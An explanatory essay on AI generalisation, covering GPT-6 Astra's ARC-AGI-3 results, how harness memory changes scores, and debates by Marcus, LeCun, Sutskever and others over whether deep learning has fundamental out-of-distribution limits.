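GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the games in its own compact notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives several examples. In a game with coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, one plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise.

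With the standard harness, Astra has to use its notes to carry what it has worked out from one request to the next. The notes are therefore better evidence of how it solved a level than an ordinary chain of thought, which a model may not follow.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added one for combat and one that modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Unlike the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues, these programs contain explicit rules, so Astra could extend them when it learned something new about the game.

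### Why memory changes the score so much

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and found two problems with the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the conversation could hold at most 42 screens.

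OpenAI changed both settings in a new harness, which kept the private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. Later models also show large gaps.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
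| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory mattered more than thinking time for Astra, which scored 96.7% with the second harness at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.7% with the standard harness at its highest. Forgetting also added to the cost of the standard test, which was about $50,000 at the lowest reasoning setting and $26,000 at the highest.

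A low score with the standard harness therefore doesn't show that a model can't work out new rules, since it may have worked them out and then lost them. The people in ARC Prize's tests remembered what they had done, so the harness that preserves reasoning gives the fairer comparison with them. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to every user and weren't developed for the test. ARC Prize now reports both scores. It keeps the standard harness so that the same conditions apply to all providers, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to manage under those conditions.

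Some harnesses give the model a strategy as well as a memory. The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol build a model of each game and make a prediction with every batch of actions. Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, for less than $20 a game. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This approach scored about 99% on the public games, though the researchers used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

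People chose the method in these cases, so they deserve part of the credit. Two months later, however, Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with a harness that only managed its memory.

### How new the games are

ARC Prize made 25 games public in March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors appeared, so the models' developers could have trained them on those games or on thousands of imitations. Outsiders can't check. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, but the public games may have been either more familiar or easier.

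ARC Prize (2026) argues that nobody can memorise the games in its hidden set. That rules out remembered solutions but not practice on similar games. Chollet originally wanted a stricter test that nobody could practise for in advance. Training a model on many games with different rules would resemble Lake and Baroni's training on many invented languages. The model would still have to discover each hidden game's rules during the test, but its success would be weaker evidence that it could handle other kinds of unfamiliar situations.

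Astra discovered the rules efficiently. With its reasoning preserved, on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

Chollet's own definition of efficiency, though, counts prior knowledge and earlier experience as well as the number of actions, and leading language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. CompressARC, which starts with no data, solves far fewer puzzles but makes much better use of its examples. So Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained model can learn new rules quickly, but it doesn't show that producing such a model is as efficient as human learning.

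### What ARC Prize thinks remains

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, in an account that Chollet reviewed before publication. It does not claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. One reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it. A scientist or a driver often has to learn from events that happen partly by chance, and may have to decide what is worth achieving.

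The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

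## What would make this a fundamental limit of deep learning

By the end of 2026, systems built on neural networks could work out the rules of hidden games and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Several well-known researchers still think that failure on unfamiliar cases is inherent to deep learning, or at least to language models, but they don't all mean the same thing by this. "Networks can't generalise out of distribution" can mean four different things, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

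### Four claims that sound alike

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No learner could do it | A proof that the available information fits two rules with different answers | Any learner, such as a person, that reliably succeeds with the same information |
| Networks can't represent the solution | A proof that no setting of the weights computes it | One set of weights that does, even if someone wrote them by hand |
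| Training doesn't find the solution | Failure across many architectures, kinds of data and loss functions | One training method that reliably finds it |
| Training finds it only at an impractical cost | A measured curve that puts success out of reach | A method with a better curve |

The cat photos that all had a red pixel are an example of the first claim, and that limit applies equally to people and hand-written programs. Mathematics can sometimes settle what networks can represent. For example, a transformer that answers immediately probably can't keep track of a long enough series of swapped cups. Transformers can represent addition, as the hand-built network that added 50-digit numbers shows.

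A failed experiment is usually evidence about how a particular network was trained. Deep learning includes every many-layered network, trained on any data with any loss function, so the failure of one design on one dataset is far from enough to show that poor out-of-distribution generalisation is a fundamental limit. Showing that would require a proof about gradient descent itself, or a long series of failures by methods that differ in more than size.

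The amount of computation that generalisation requires can matter as much as whether it is possible at all. Suppose the error on unfamiliar cases falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation. If α is 0.3, that is about 10 times as much, but if α is 0.05, it is about a million times as much, which no developer could afford. However, α depends on the method and the data, so a very small α for one method doesn't rule out a larger one for another.

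### Marcus on cases far from the examples

Marcus has argued for a limit longer than almost anyone. His case, as Marcus set it out in 2024, has four steps:

- Neural networks generalise well near their training examples and badly far from them, as his 1998 experiments showed.
- The cause is the local way in which networks learn, so the problem is inherent.
- No training set can sample every unusual case, so more data widens the region where a network works but always leaves cases outside it.
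- Symbolic rules apply to any case, however unfamiliar, so a reliable system needs symbols as well as networks.

Marcus takes the example "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev" from the psychologist Steven Pinker. An English speaker can form this past tense even though the verb resembles no other. Marcus and Pinker concluded that the brain handles irregular verbs such as "sing" by similarity and regular verbs by a rule. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus made the general point that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

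The claim about distance needs a measure of distance that researchers fix in advance. If a case counts as far away only because a network failed on it, no result could prove the claim wrong. The local-learning explanation is also too broad, since the 1998 copying failure disappeared when a network used the same weights for every digit. Farné and colleagues showed that a single network can hold both a rule and its exceptions, so the past tense doesn't by itself require two systems.

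Marcus's driving example shows a difficulty with the hybrid systems he proposes. After a car crashed into an overturned double trailer, the computer scientist Phil Koopman explained that its system hadn't been trained on pictures of one and couldn't identify it. Marcus replies that a car needs a general rule, "don't run into big things". That rule would help a car that detects an obstacle but can't identify it. But his hybrids leave pattern recognition to the neural network, so the rule wouldn't help if the network failed to detect the obstacle.

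Marcus's recent statements are more qualified. He wrote in 2025 that large language models are "just one form of deep learning" and that others might thrive, especially if they work better with symbols. In October 2026, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, he allowed in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he called it "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that it took months of expert guidance and relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts the success will carry over to medicine and business, because they have nothing like that library.

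The point about guidance doesn't apply to all AI mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's observation that most of OpenAI's 377 October results came from a single prompt. But Marcus had complained that OpenAI didn't disclose the failure rate, and 377 successes in 400 attempts would mean something very different from 377 in 400,000.

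The doubt that success in mathematics will spread is narrower than the claim that generative AI fails on anything far enough from its training examples, and easier to test. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against the doubt, because they come with no proof checker and no library. Epoch AI's experiment on inventing a training method supports it.

Marcus also stands by Apple's puzzle experiments. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he says that the widely shared reply, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", was AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. That is a good reason to check its arguments, but its objection to the River Crossing test is correct, because some of those puzzles had no solution.

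### LeCun on learning from text

Yann LeCun criticises the reliance on text but still favours neural networks. He co-wrote the 2021 paper which argued that networks extrapolate all the time, and he now favours what he calls world models, which are networks that learn physical laws and causes so that they can predict the results of actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build them at his startup, AMI, and that he regards large language models as a dead end.

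LeCun compares the amount of text available to train a model with the amount of visual data a young child receives. As IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in November 2026, he estimates that a typical large model trains on 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion would be nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI, because it captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know.

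He also argues that the physical world is much harder to predict than language. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepts that next-word prediction works very well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

The byte count is a poor measure of what a learner can use. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation into a few megabytes. People blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn about objects and causes through touch, hearing and language. A better way to compare text with video would be to train similar networks on each and test them on the same physical problems. Kar's study gives LeCun some support, since learning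 to predict videos helped networks more than learning to label them.

Even if LeCun is right about text, his conclusion applies to only one kind of training data. Many leading models also learn from images and, during reinforcement learning, from the results of their own actions. Driverless taxis show that networks can handle the physical world on chosen streets and in chosen weather, although Waymo's trouble with construction zones fits his view that the rest of the physical world is hard.

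### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue for a limit on language models that no increase in size or data could remove. Under their definition, a model can't reliably do a task if any of these conditions holds:

- The answer lies outside the convex hull of the training data.
- The task needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain.
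- The task depends on information from after the training cutoff.

They tested the idea on one electrical circuit. They measured voltage and current during a short circuit in which diodes limited the voltage. In an ordinary resistor, voltage is proportional to current. With the diodes, it follows

v = iR + nV_T · ln(i / I_s)

where i is the current, R is the resistance of the path, V_T depends on temperature, and n and I_s are properties of the diode. The researchers then asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that would generate realistic measurements. In one version, the model received only the basic voltages and currents. In another, it also received a full description of the circuit, the sensor and the procedure.

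Both versions failed. Given only the basic values, the model generated voltages and currents that fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas the typical discrepancy in the real data was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because two noisy instruments never agree exactly. Given the full description, the model generated only data below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect. The second failure is more informative because the description included the diodes.

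The experiment can't support a conclusion about all language models because it used only one circuit and one class of model. It also didn't test how engineers would do on the same task without touching the equipment. A program can add independent noise to each reading in two lines, so the suspiciously exact data don't show that the model was unable to produce noisier data.

The theory has deeper problems. Bonnasse-Gahot found that lying outside the convex hull is a poor predictor of a network's error. The condition about dates is true, but people can't report events they haven't heard of either. The condition about causal reasoning is nearly circular, because nobody can list the causal knowledge in a model's weights, so in practice a task would be judged to lie beyond the horizon only if the model failed at it. Kimuya and colleagues also require anyone who claims that a future model has crossed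 the horizon to show a change in its design, so no success by an ordinary language model could count against the theory.

One of their remedies is to let the model call a physics simulator. They acknowledge that the result would no longer be a pure language model, but many language models already run inside a harness that lets them use such tools.

### Agents as a way round the limit

Wang and colleagues base their whole position on outside tools. In a May 2026 paper, they argue that there is a "parameter coverage ceiling", a set of cases that no practical change to a model's weights can handle. Some of these cases require information that is in neither the weights nor the test input, such as yesterday's news. Others require exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers.

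Their answer is an agent that diagnoses whether and how a case is unfamiliar, chooses among several responses, uses outside resources when they would help, and checks the result before accepting it. It would search for the answer to a question about yesterday, use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication, and might adjust its own weights for an unfamiliar kind of medical image. It could also decline to answer or ask a person.

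Wang and colleagues prove that adding resources can only extend what a system can do, a result they call "tautological by design". The two parts of the ceiling, missing information and exact computation, are also different kinds of limit. Missing information stops any learner, including people. The claim about exact computation rests on a sketch and on experiments in which networks failed at long calculations, but the hand-built addition network was exact. For a model that can write out its steps, carrying them out reliably is a more serious obstacle than being able to represent the calculation.

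The paper rejects the objection that larger models will solve the problem, because models still invent facts and no amount of scaling can supply a fact from after training. It concedes two other objections. Agents can fail in new ways, because a search can return the wrong document and errors can build up over several steps. The paper also withdraws an earlier claim that agents can do everything other methods can, since a choice made during training can't always be reproduced afterwards.

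The hardest part for an agent is recognising that a problem is unfamiliar. Smudged handwriting looks unfamiliar, but a sum in base eight doesn't, so an agent might never check it. Even recognising the problem isn't enough, because the agent can still get bad help, as when a Waymo car in Austin asked about a school bus and got the wrong answer.

### Failures that later systems overcame

The case against a fundamental limit draws on many failures that were later overcome, including failures to carry out the command "jump twice", solve Chollet's grid puzzles and write programs in obscure languages. The fixes included different data, different training and a better harness, so each failure was a limit of a particular system rather than of deep learning in general.

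A record like this should make people wary of calling the next failure permanent. It doesn't prove that every failure is temporary, and some of the successes may have been patches. In the comments on the 2025 article in which Marcus discussed the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, one reader reported getting a correct eight-disc solution from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another reported success with nine discs and asked whether OpenAI had adjusted the model to make it work, which nobody outside the company could tell.

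The argument that broad training data make the limit unimportant works only if models can combine familiar parts in new ways, which is itself a form of out-of-distribution generalisation. Even if training data include almost everything people write and do, and few useful tasks are truly foreign to a model, the data can't cover every combination of features. Suppose a task has ten features with twenty possible values each. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations, and a trillion different examples would cover at most a tenth of them. With twelve features, the same number of examples would cover about 0.02% of the combinations, although all 240 separate values could appear in a small dataset.

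Researchers can test whether a larger model generalises better or has only seen more by plotting accuracy against distance from the training data, using a distance measure chosen beforehand. When models are compared on cases equally far from their own training data, the larger model's advantage should remain if it generalises better and shrink if it has only seen more. Voigt and colleagues could make such a comparison because they controlled all their training data. In their small transformers, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew.

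Whether there are "few useful tasks" also depends on counting tasks by how often they occur. Overturned trailers are rare, but a self-driving car still has to avoid them. Attackers can make a rare case common, as they did against Go programs, and scientists look for cases that nobody has described. Broad coverage may be enough for drafting an email.

### Whether a hybrid still counts as deep learning

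In many recent successes, a model wrote programs, an interpreter ran them, and sometimes a proof checker rejected mistakes. These successes refute several supposed limits of deep learning if the combined system counts as deep learning, but otherwise they may support Marcus's view that networks need symbols.

Researchers disagree about how far to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Scientific American reports that IBM is backing this combination, called neurosymbolic AI, as a path to AGI. LeCun, while still at Meta, called such approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems built around human knowledge.

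Sutton objects to hand-crafting, so it matters who supplied the symbols. When Astra wrote a program to predict guards' patrols in a maze game, it supplied the rules itself. The interpreter would have run a wrong program too, so the network did the generalising and the interpreter carried out the steps reliably. A calculator is different because people put the rules of arithmetic into it. Lean falls in between. The model chooses the steps of a proof, but it gets feedback from Lean on which steps fail, and Lean's library contains a great deal of human mathematics.

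GPT-5.4 did much worse in Brainfuck when it couldn't write programs to generate the code, which shows how much it depended on them. The model used this method without being told to, so the result suggests that symbols are useful, but not that people have to build them into the model.

Built-in symbolic structure can still save a lot of data. Case and Danger's symbolic program solves grid puzzles and also rediscovers differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. By contrast, the orbit model of Vafa and colleagues was trained on 10 million simulated sequences and did not learn Newton's law. The comparison is uneven, because a program that searches for differential equations only considers the right kind of answer. Case and Danger also don't want the field to give up neural networks.

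The argument that minds must contain symbols has also weakened. Lampinen (2026), in *Setting your own homework*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks made of symbolic rules. In one study, people worked out short programs that turned one list of whole numbers into another, and a model that learned by building programs matched their behaviour best. Any learner that did well on those tasks would have to behave roughly like a program. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) proposes that symbolic systems remain a useful description of what a mind computes, while neural networks increasingly explain how it does so. On this view, a network can follow a rule without containing a separate mechanism for following rules.

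A limit is arguably not fundamental to deep learning if it applies only to a network with no notes, no tools and no room to write out its steps. People also rely on paper, computers and colleagues, and few would call the brain's inability to multiply twenty-digit numbers unaided a fundamental limit. Knowing about the network's limit still helps engineers decide what to add.

### Whether people are the right standard

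Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that people need fewer examples and learn without anyone scoring each attempt. A teenager, for example, can drive after about ten hours of practice, partly because they can sense for themselves how well they are doing.

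Sutskever accepts that evolution may partly explain why people generalise better than neural networks. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with very useful biases for vision and movement. But people also learn algebra and programming quickly and reliably, though our ancestors needed neither, so he thinks people may have a better learning method. He doubts that training with 100 times as much computation would transform AI, and he expects progress to depend on new ideas.

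People's ability to learn algebra is questionable evidence that they have a better learning method than neural networks. Mathematics is recent, but it may draw on much older abilities, such as following relations between objects or using language, so evolution may still have contributed to it.

Sutskever is also more hopeful than the quotation suggests. He takes people as proof that better generalisation is possible, and believes a machine-learning principle explains it, although he wouldn't describe that principle in public. The obstacle he mentions is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, in which case matching people would take more compute. So he claims that networks trained with current methods generalise worse than people, but he doesn't claim that this is a fundamental limit of networks.

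How much less data people use than models depends on how the data is measured. Reading 20 trillion words at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take a person more than 400,000 years, so measured in text, a model needs vastly more. Measured in raw bytes, as LeCun does, a four-year-old has already taken in as much as the model. Neither measure includes what evolution contributes. The human genome's roughly three billion letters fit in 750 megabytes, which is far too little to store a lifetime of examples but possibly enough for a very good inductive bias.

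People also do badly on many unfamiliar problems. Many lose track of the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and by OpenAI's estimate the average person tested fell well short of a full score on ARC-AGI-3. Almost everyone would fail a standard set by the best person who ever worked on a problem, but an average person's first attempt may be too lenient a standard for a car or a medical device, where what matters is how often and how badly the system fails.

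One person's success at a task is relevant to whether deep learning has a fundamental limit, even if most people fail, because it shows that some learner can do the task. It can't show whether a network fails because of its architecture, its training or its lack of experience. Finding that out would take a comparison in which people and models start with similar relevant knowledge and get the same information, tools and practice. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this than most tests, and there Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the typical successful person. Sutskever made his remark about generalisation almost a year before that result, but his comparison was broader than games. He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn, so a closer test of his claim would follow a model and a new employee through months of the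 same unfamiliar job.
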